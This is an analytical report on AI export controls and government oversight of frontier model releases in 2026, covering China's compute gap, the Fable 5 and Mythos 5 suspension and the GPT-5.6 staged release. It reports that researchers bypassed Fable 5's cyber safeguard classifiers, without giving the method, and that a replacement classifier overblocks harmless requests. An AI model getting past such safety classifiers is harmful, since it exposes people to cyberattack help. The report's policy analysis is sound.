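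The most detailed public evidence about a single Chinese site comes from Epoch AI's November 2026 study of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Cottier and Bye bought satellite images and identified four buildings with enough cooling equipment for AI servers. They calculated from the type, size and number of the cooling units that the buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. They then used the buildings' opening dates, and Huawei's estimated sales at the time, to work out which chips were probably inside. Vapour over a cooling tower and blurred fan blades helped show that three of the buildings were running, but the fourth had apparently not started yet.

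Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equal to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. It is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, where they found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. It has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

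China has plenty of electricity, so Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag mainly to the export controls. If the 113,000 chips at Horinger were Nvidia B300s, the site would have the computing power of about 280,000 H100s, though it would also need more electricity. One campus is not enough to judge the whole country, and Chinese developers may spread their work over many smaller sites. But at Horinger, Huawei had the land, buildings and electricity to do more, and lacked better chips.

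### Models only months behind

The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in compute. *US vs China* cites Stanford University's AI Index for a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the two countries' best models in March 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. These figures may not be comparable, because the 2023 figure is a range across several tests and the 2026 figure seems to come from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Most voters ask fairly ordinary questions, so Arena's scores can miss differences on very hard problems.

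Estimates in months suggest that the American lead over China in AI is small. In late November, Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, put it at three to six months and thought it could grow to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gave nine months as the upper end.

Chinese developers can keep up on much less compute partly because they don't have to repeat the failed experiments of whoever first showed that a method works, and they can train on a stronger model's answers. They have also become more efficient, for example by processing many users' requests together. And they have had more compute than the controls were meant to allow, because of the H800, rented data centres and smuggling. The shortage probably limits how many customers a developer can serve and how many experiments it can run more than it limits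 the score of its best model.

Export controls on chips have delayed at least one model. SemiAnalysis reports that training of DeepSeek's next-generation model took longer than planned because the company used Huawei chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes such problems to the software for Chinese chips, which it describes as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for some years when they can get them.

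### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls backfired by pushing China to build its own alternatives, and point out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during more than three years of tightening restrictions. The newsletter Geopolitechs predicts that once Chinese customers are used to local suppliers and programmers depend on local software, Nvidia may find the market closed even if the United States lifts its restrictions.

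The narrowing gap is weak evidence for this view. Chinese companies had just begun to build chatbots in early 2023, so they would probably have caught up a good deal under any policy. Changes in demand are better evidence. China had subsidised its chip industry since long before 2022, but AI developers there still preferred to buy from Nvidia. Because of the controls, Huawei gained customers who had no alternative, and the H20 reversals showed those customers that Washington could end their supply overnight. Beijing did not change course even after the H200 offer.

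Defenders of the controls reply that the gap would be even smaller without them. They argue that China would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, and that its developers would meanwhile have had all the Nvidia chips they could afford. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that the main task for the United States and its allies is to avoid squandering their lead by helping China catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them, so both companies have a commercial interest in their positions.

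Rhodium Group's scenarios help show the conditions under which each side would be right. They compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including rented chips. In the looser scenario, Chinese companies rent openly from American cloud companies, while in the stricter one, the US government cuts off rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

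| US policy | American advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the American total is about the same in both cases, strict enforcement would leave Chinese companies with roughly 40% less compute in 2027 (1 − 7/12). The columns for 2030 assume that American policy doesn't affect the growth of Chinese chipmaking, which the critics dispute. If they are right, and Chinese chipmaking grows quickly under strict controls but slowly under loose ones, the American advantage in 2030 is five times in either case. On these numbers, strict controls would give the United States a larger lead for several years without shrinking its lead in 2030, but China would enter the next decade with a much stronger chip industry. How much that matters depends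 on whether the next few years of AI development are decisive, as Anthropic thinks.

Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle rather than either scenario, because American officials fear Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree.

Better data could settle some of this, starting with a count of advanced chips by user as well as by location. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute, or how companies evade the controls, unless cloud providers have to identify their customers. Applications under the November rule and the reports on exempt sales will supply part of that information, though the government may keep it secret.

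Huawei's order books would be the best evidence of whether export controls or Chinese policy drove China's move toward self-sufficiency. If orders jumped when the US government blocked the H20 in April 2025 and fell back when it relented in July, the controls were creating demand for Chinese chips. If orders grew steadily through both changes, Chinese policy was probably the main cause. Investment by SMIC and the memory manufacturers would also be evidence, but it would respond more slowly because factories take years to build.

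The deadline of 17 February 2027 offers another test, because some Chinese developers rent most of their compute abroad while others rely on chips at home. If the developers that rent abroad release new models later than the others over the following year, or their new models perform worse, the lost compute is the likely reason. A general slowdown among Chinese developers would be harder to interpret, because American companies began to crack down on distillation the same month the rule took effect.

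## Can a government control who uses a finished model?

Chip controls limit what a developer can train. In June 2026 the US government also used export law to restrict two models that were already on the market. It ordered Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to them, and within hours Anthropic had switched them off for all its customers, including Americans.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

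Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of people working on its safeguards in the month before launch. The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that might help a cyberattack.

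Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, found a way around some of these safeguards, and the finding reached the White House. Accounts of what happened next conflict. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued with senior officials about the bypass in several calls before the order, so the company at least knew they were worried.

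The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. It required a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone the same day and left its older models running.

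Two weeks of talks followed. According to Fortune (2026), co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other officials while Amodei stayed in the background, which helped reduce friction. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). His letter did not mention Fable 5. The more dangerous model therefore became available again first, presumably because the government could name every organisation that would have it.

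On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No statute required government approval for a model. Foreign partners in Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing wider access with officials.

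### How serious was the bypass?

Sacks said the bypass gave users "the operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's reaction when officials raised the problem.

The best argument for the government starts from Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its safeguards. An official who learned of one way past them could not tell that afternoon whether there were more serious ones. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, written by an export lawyer for Centre Law Group, calls a fast, sweeping suspension "the conservative move" in that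 position, because the government can stop the export first and argue about the technical merits afterwards.

On the night of the order, Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow, meaning that it unlocked one kind of answer rather than the wide range of dangerous abilities a "universal" bypass would unlock. Nobody had found a universal bypass for Fable 5. The company argued that perfect resistance to bypasses is probably impossible for any developer, so a government that recalled a model over every narrow finding would stop all new releases.

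Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. Several less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

These tests are the most specific evidence either side has published, though they come from the company with the most to gain from them. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the safeguards from before and after the order. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department recalled a product whose safeguards its own specialists rated highly.

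The government did not explain why it acted against only one developer. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that if such limits were lawful and necessary, officials should apply them to many more models. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court, and R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* described the order as selective treatment of "a disfavored firm". On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether the ability that worried him was unique to Anthropic and whether his department had judged all models by the same standard. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. The department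 had published no criteria for imposing or lifting the restriction.

### Foreign staff and unknown nationalities

American export law treats some conversations inside the United States as exports. Suppose an engineer from India works in San Francisco on a temporary visa, and her employer shows her the design of a controlled machine. The law treats this as an export to India. The rule does not apply to citizens or to foreigners with permanent residence.

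The June letter used this concept, called a deemed export, so it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The second letter, on 26 June, exempted the foreign staff of Anthropic and of the listed organisations.

Foreign customers were harder to identify. Anthropic's usual checks show where an account is based, but they don't identify a Canadian living in Chicago who has an American phone number and payment card. Company accounts provide even less information about individual users. If a hospital in Ohio connects Fable 5 to a tool that 300 programmers use, Anthropic sees requests from the hospital and cannot tell which programmers are Canadian. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned clients that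 the restriction could also cover automated agents and any system that passes foreign employees' requests to the model.

A passport would show one person's nationality, but Anthropic had asked only some users for identity documents and could not have collected them from hundreds of millions of people on a Friday evening. It has since prepared for another such order. The law firm HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic changed its privacy policy in June to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. That might let it keep individual American subscribers connected next time. Business customers would still have to check their own staff.

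Officials may have wanted the complete shutdown. According to a reporter's post collected by Backlist, Amodei told Lutnick that the ban on foreign use meant "we can't have the model out", and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." If the report is accurate, the government used a rule about foreigners to recall the model from everyone. Export law gives the Commerce Department no direct power over what Americans in America may use, but the ban cut them off too because nobody could apply it to foreigners alone.

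### Does answering a question count as an export?

The Commerce Department issued its order as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. *Just Security*'s "Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic 'Export Controls Directive'" reports that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department had never used one so broadly.

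The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the export regulations on goods that might reach military-intelligence services in certain countries, including Russia and China. It fits an order about all foreigners badly, since most foreigners have no connection to those services. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. The four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the consultation procedure that this section requires.

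A more basic difficulty is that the user of a hosted model receives its answers but not the model itself. A deemed export must be a "release" of technology or source code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that a user who never sees the weights, architecture or code has received no such release. Similarly, the regulations already exclude giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States from deemed exports, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct some of the source code from it.

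The Commerce Department's past statements also suggest that export controls do not cover remote use of software. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opinions that allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad also left remote use of software uncontrolled, and that these opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026, the House passed a bill called the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that authority.

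The government could defend the order in two ways. It could argue that access amounts to release because it makes distillation possible, a danger that Anthropic itself has stressed. Or it could argue that some answers are controlled technology, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and working attack software may be such an item. The second argument seems stronger to me, but it justifies blocking only dangerous answers. To justify blocking everything else, the government would have to show that the safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the point in dispute.

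The government's legal case is much stronger for the weights. They are the technology itself, so giving them to a foreign engineer is probably a release, and Anthropic would have had trouble contesting that part of the order.

Anthropic obeyed the order before any court had ruled on the department's authority to issue it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded that authority. The controls ended a week later, which left little for a court to stop. Anthropic had objected in public but chose to negotiate. It had recently filed for a stock market listing, its newest product was earning nothing, and a court victory after several months would have been worth very little. When a government wants quick compliance, doubtful authority over a hosted model may be almost as effective as clear authority.

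### The control on weights that nobody enforced

In June 2026, the regulations contained a control designed for AI models, but it covered only their weights. BIS had created it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, under the classification number 4E091. It required a licence to export the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that only the largest training runs reach. Models with published weights were exempt.

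The export control category for model weights stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster explains. Several lawyers writing about Fable 5 had treated it as already gone because the Trump administration had declined to enforce the Diffusion Rule. Its survival made little practical difference, because a licence requirement for weights applies when a developer copies a model to a data centre abroad or gives it to a foreign engineer, but not when customers use a hosted model.

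The powers that the government used against Anthropic did not depend on 4E091 and outlasted it. BIS can still send "is informed" letters and try to impose interim controls. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also place models in a temporary category, 0Y521, and publish the technical threshold at which a model falls into it. Developers would then at least know in advance which models were at risk.

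The US government could also use financial sanctions. The Treasury already bars Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. But the law behind most sanctions protects "informational materials" such as books and films, and a court might decide that a model's answers count as such materials. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a stronger legal basis than any of these options.

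### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic's most concrete concession was a new classifier, trained in cooperation with the government, which blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained about this and about refusals to answer basic biology questions.

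The company also made four promises about future models:

- It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- It will tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing.
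- It will work with other developers and the government on a voluntary security standard.

Part of this was already happening. Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and US officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The research teams and the compute look newer. None of the four promises has a published quantity or deadline, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic keeps them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, nonetheless saw a change of attitude at Anthropic, which had refused to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

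Anthropic also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale would rate how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score close to zero on the first measure. An agreed scale might have shortened the argument in June if officials had accepted the developers' scoring.

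### Allies look for guarantees

When the controls ended, Chatham House said the EU would "presumably" regain the access to Mythos it had lost under the order. A European Commission spokesman said the affair "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty". The CEPA think tank reports that even the European Parliament's most pro-technology members called it a wake-up call. One of them, the former Meta executive Aura Salla, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight.

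Lutnick brought an offer to the G7 summit in France that month to give countries the United States regarded as "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models. RUSI reports that European leaders met President Trump and Amodei there but did not discuss the directive, and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

The offer did not address the allies' main complaint. As CEPA notes, Washington could remove a country from the trusted list as easily as it had added it. Being based in an allied country might not be enough to secure a company access. Semafor reports that US officials were worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider.

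The order gave governments and companies promoting alternatives to American models a stronger argument than they had in May, but most of their projects predated it. The Commission had already announced its technological sovereignty package, which includes support for European AI tools. Chile's president had presented Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February. A group of British companies including BAE Systems announced a "fully sovereign" frontier model around the time of the order, though they can hardly have planned it in a few days.

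Chinese companies were best placed to use that argument because they had finished products, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Huawei was marketing DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. Some alternatives with local names are also built on Chinese models, such as Rio de Janeiro's, which is based on Qwen.

### Did customers leave?

Four days after the order, Fortune (2026) predicted that foreign customers might "drift toward homegrown options", but noted that Europe had no real competitor to the American models. Politicians' speeches and product launches show that people wanted alternatives, but not that anyone stopped paying for Claude.

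Anthropic's revenue gives no sign of a mass departure of customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts it at $16.8 billion for July to September, 45% more than in the previous three months. Growth was slower than before, but he attributes this to customers' dislike of Fable 5's data-retention rules, disappointing versions of Anthropic's other models and stronger competition from OpenAI. Others blamed the summer season.

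Company-wide revenue is a poor measure of a 19-day interruption. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* notes that customers had used Fable 5 for only three days before it became unavailable, too short a time to depend on it. The easiest replacement was another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, because it never went offline.

The growth of Chinese models does not settle the question either. By February, four months before the order, they already accounted for most of the tokens used by OpenRouter's most popular models, so a later rise could be a continuation of that trend.

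Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the government could impose similar restrictions again and that these could do "significant reputational harm" among customers and partners, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). However, companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus because shareholders may sue over one they left out.

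Comparing American and foreign customers would provide much better evidence. Both groups lost the same model for the same 19 days, but only the foreign customers had reason to fear that the US government would single them out next time. If their spending on Claude fell relative to American customers' spending after June, political risk would be the likely cause. Anthropic presumably has these figures, and the large cloud companies could make a similar comparison. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the claim that the order drove users away is a reasonable but unconfirmed prediction.

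### What the order changed

Anthropic complied fully, and did more than the letter required by cutting off Americans too. It clearly changed course, since it had launched Fable 5 three days earlier, had reportedly refused to withdraw it when asked, and published its objections the night it complied. Few government interventions in AI offer such clear evidence of what the company would otherwise have done.

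The order served some of the government's possible aims better than others. If officials wanted Anthropic to close the bypass, they succeeded within three weeks, though Anthropic was already in talks with them and might have fixed it without a worldwide recall. If they wanted to keep a dangerous ability from foreign attackers, the gain was probably small, because Anthropic's tests suggest that attackers could get the same help from other models, including a Chinese one. Meanwhile, the defenders in Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. The order also worked against the administration's goal of making American AI indispensable abroad, because it gave allies a reason to doubt the supply.

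The episode supports Farrell and Newman's expectation that a state can use a hub on its territory to shut others out, with two qualifications. First, the Commerce Department lacked the clear domestic authority they thought necessary, but an old procedure and a doubtful reading of the law were enough against a company that could not wait for a judge to rule. Second, the department could not exclude users selectively, and its attempt to bar one class of them removed the model from everybody.

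Admitting users by name worked better. The list of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 organisations without opening it to the public, much as Anthropic's own list had done in April. A government can probably run such a system for a specialised tool with a few hundred or a few thousand institutional users. For a consumer product like Fable 5, which could have hundreds of millions of users, the Commerce Department had found no option between blocking everyone and allowing everyone.

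## Can a government change release timing by asking?

A government that asks avoids the legal difficulties of the June order against Anthropic, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court. The US government has mostly asked since then. In response to its best-documented request, made in late June 2026, OpenAI limited a new model to about 20 companies for 13 days.

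### Testing by agreement

The government first asked companies for access to their models, not for delays in releasing them. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government testing body that is now CAISI examine their major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

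These agreements require little of a developer. The developer gets free testing by specialists, some of whom know things about weapons and hacking that it cannot legally know, and it keeps control of the launch date. The companies complied, and CAISI saw models it would otherwise have seen only after release. No company is known to have changed a launch date as a result.

CAISI's position became less secure just as officials began to care more about testing. An executive order gave the most important decision about new models to an intelligence agency rather than to CAISI. A week later, on 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the unit. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office defended it as a trusted resource for American developers and praised its published comparisons of Chinese and American models.

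### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It instructs federal agencies but not companies. Section 3 gave the agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark is secret and measures how capable AI models are at cyberattack and defence. The director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners with officials.

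The period ends when the first outside partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the public waits after partners get access. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could give officials two days without going against the order. Because the request is so loose, compliance would be very weak evidence of government influence.

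Section 3 states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model, but Section 5 preserves all existing agency powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later.

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but rejected it a few hours before, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the two texts. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials had pressed for 14. The signed order shortened the 90-day period and added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the industry and thought the order was otherwise substantially the same.

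The cut may have mattered more than Cooksey allows. Less than three months after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, OpenAI had a model that it called competitive, so a full 90-day review could have used up most of a developer's lead. When the companies and their allies got the government to change its plan, the government had not yet changed any of their own plans.

### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

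OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model at the White House in early June. Later that month two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. According to its source, officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

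Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to Altman on 24 June. According to Axios, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Techopedia reports that he warned Altman against releasing it without prior approval. Such a warning is hard to distinguish from an order, whereas Axios's account could describe a cautious official checking on progress.

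OpenAI launched the limited version on 26 June. It sent the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback on them, according to Roytburg and Nolan. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or the total to be as low as 20.

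OpenAI said in its announcement that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and network defenders. The company accepted it as the best route to a broad release within weeks. Altman told his staff much the same and hoped to open the model to everyone a "couple of weeks later".

CAISI carried out more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also quotes a White House official who rejected the whole description: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said decisions about timing belonged entirely to the companies.

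OpenAI complied, and the request clearly changed who got the model first. It is less clear whether the request changed the date of the general release, because OpenAI has not published its original date. On 26 June it still planned to have people try to break its safeguards for two more weeks, and the public launch came 13 days later. The request delayed the launch by those 13 days if OpenAI had meant to launch publicly on 26 June and test afterwards, but by very little if it would have finished the tests before any broad release. OpenAI's objections suggest that it expected to lose something, though that could have been customers and goodwill more than time.

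The government wanted to know that the safeguards were adequate before attackers could try them. It got nearly two weeks to check, but neither CAISI nor OpenAI has published what the additional tests found or whether OpenAI changed the model because of them. Meanwhile, anyone defending a hospital's network who was not on the list had to wait for access.

### A framework that few people have read

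Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. The order had required them to design it "with AI developers", but Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details when the White House called companies to a meeting on 4 August. Representatives of more than ten firms attended, and Fortune (2026) reports that they agreed to the arrangement.

The White House decided not to publish its AI model evaluation framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". CBS News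 found the framework still unpublished on 10 September.

People who attended have disclosed some of the contents. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the reviews already under way. The next day, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework covers closed models and exempts those with open weights. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told the companies they were considering extending it to open-weight models.

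According to a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), officials told executives that the government would use the reviews to check whether new models could help make biological weapons, or could break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. The executive order concerns only cyber capabilities, so a check for biological weapons goes beyond its text. Officials also reportedly told the executives that the government *would* review their models, wording that does not fit an optional review.

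The national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary jointly lead the framework, with no single official in charge, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (高, 2026). A developer that disagrees with a reviewer may not know whom to ask.

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their main complaint, which was that secrecy entrenches the largest developers because officials had briefed those developers and left out most smaller and open-source companies. In June the law firm Ropes & Gray had raised related concerns that a developer might not know in advance whether its model is above a secret threshold, and that companies chosen as trusted partners could get the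 most capable models before their competitors.

The complaint is convincing for a fairly small group of developers, because most small developers either have models far below the frontier or publish their weights and so are exempt. But a start-up with a strong closed model might learn that it needs a review only after promising customers a release date, while OpenAI can plan a launch around a review it has read about and discussed with officials. Customers left off the partner lists may have more to lose. A bank that can use the newest model to search its software for flaws a month before its competitors gains an advantage that no published rule entitles it to.

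The government has good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since developers could train a model to score just below a published threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities worry the NSA most. But it could publish how to apply, how long a review takes and how to contest the result without revealing anything about the tests.

The exemption for open weights probably undermines the government's aim more than the secrecy does. The review covers only closed models, which developers can still switch off after release. Including open-weight models would only partly help, because an American framework has little influence over developers in China.

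### Releases since August

OpenAI's Astra was the first big test. On 1 September the company announced that it would soon release the model broadly but at first limit its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. The arrangement looks much like the one in the executive order, but also like what OpenAI's own safety framework would have led it to do. The government therefore cannot take much credit without evidence that OpenAI had earlier planned a less cautious release.

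No delay to Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 has become public, but this is only weak evidence that the reviews were quick. Companies seldom announce a launch date far in advance, so a developer could launch three weeks late because of a confidential review and not mention it.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives some reason to think a government can change release timing by asking. It reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and "occasionally slows" them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". It names none of these models. If they are only Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, the report adds little to what was known in July. If they include later models, the White House's statement that timing is entirely up to the companies was no longer true by the autumn.

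Knowing when the government first had access to each model, and when the developer had planned to launch it, would settle most of this question. Developers could include both dates in the safety reports they already publish with new models, without putting any classified test at risk.

### The cryptography request

In the autumn the NSA reportedly made a request about research, long before any release. Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects bank payments and private messages. VandeHei reports that both companies and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

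The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency had made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating closely with it. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but could not establish whether all the companies had paused.

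Anthropic (2026) published the companies' answer on 5 December as *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They also said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

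The statement mentions neither a request nor a pause. It defends the research by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time and that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads this as pushing back against restrictions on American companies. The White House nonetheless promoted the statement, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, praised the companies' cooperation. Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

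It is therefore unclear what the NSA asked for, and even less clear whether anyone complied. Restricting access and withholding methods would have served the agency's purpose, but a responsible company might well do both without being asked. The clearest change is that the companies brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics, from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NSA had publicly urged everyone on 2 December to make that move, but Anthropic and OpenAI had seen the weaknesses themselves and hardly needed persuading.

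A pause in research is also much harder to check than a limited launch. Anyone could see on 27 June that GPT-5.6 was not on general sale. To confirm that a developer had stopped work on a mathematical problem, the NSA would need to know what the developer's researchers, and increasingly its models, were doing each day. The proposed small team may have been an attempt to get this information from inside the company.

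### When is a request voluntary?

OpenAI and the White House both described the company's limited launch as voluntary, but others found the word misleading. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the United States had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the framework a system of soft compliance. In her view, companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

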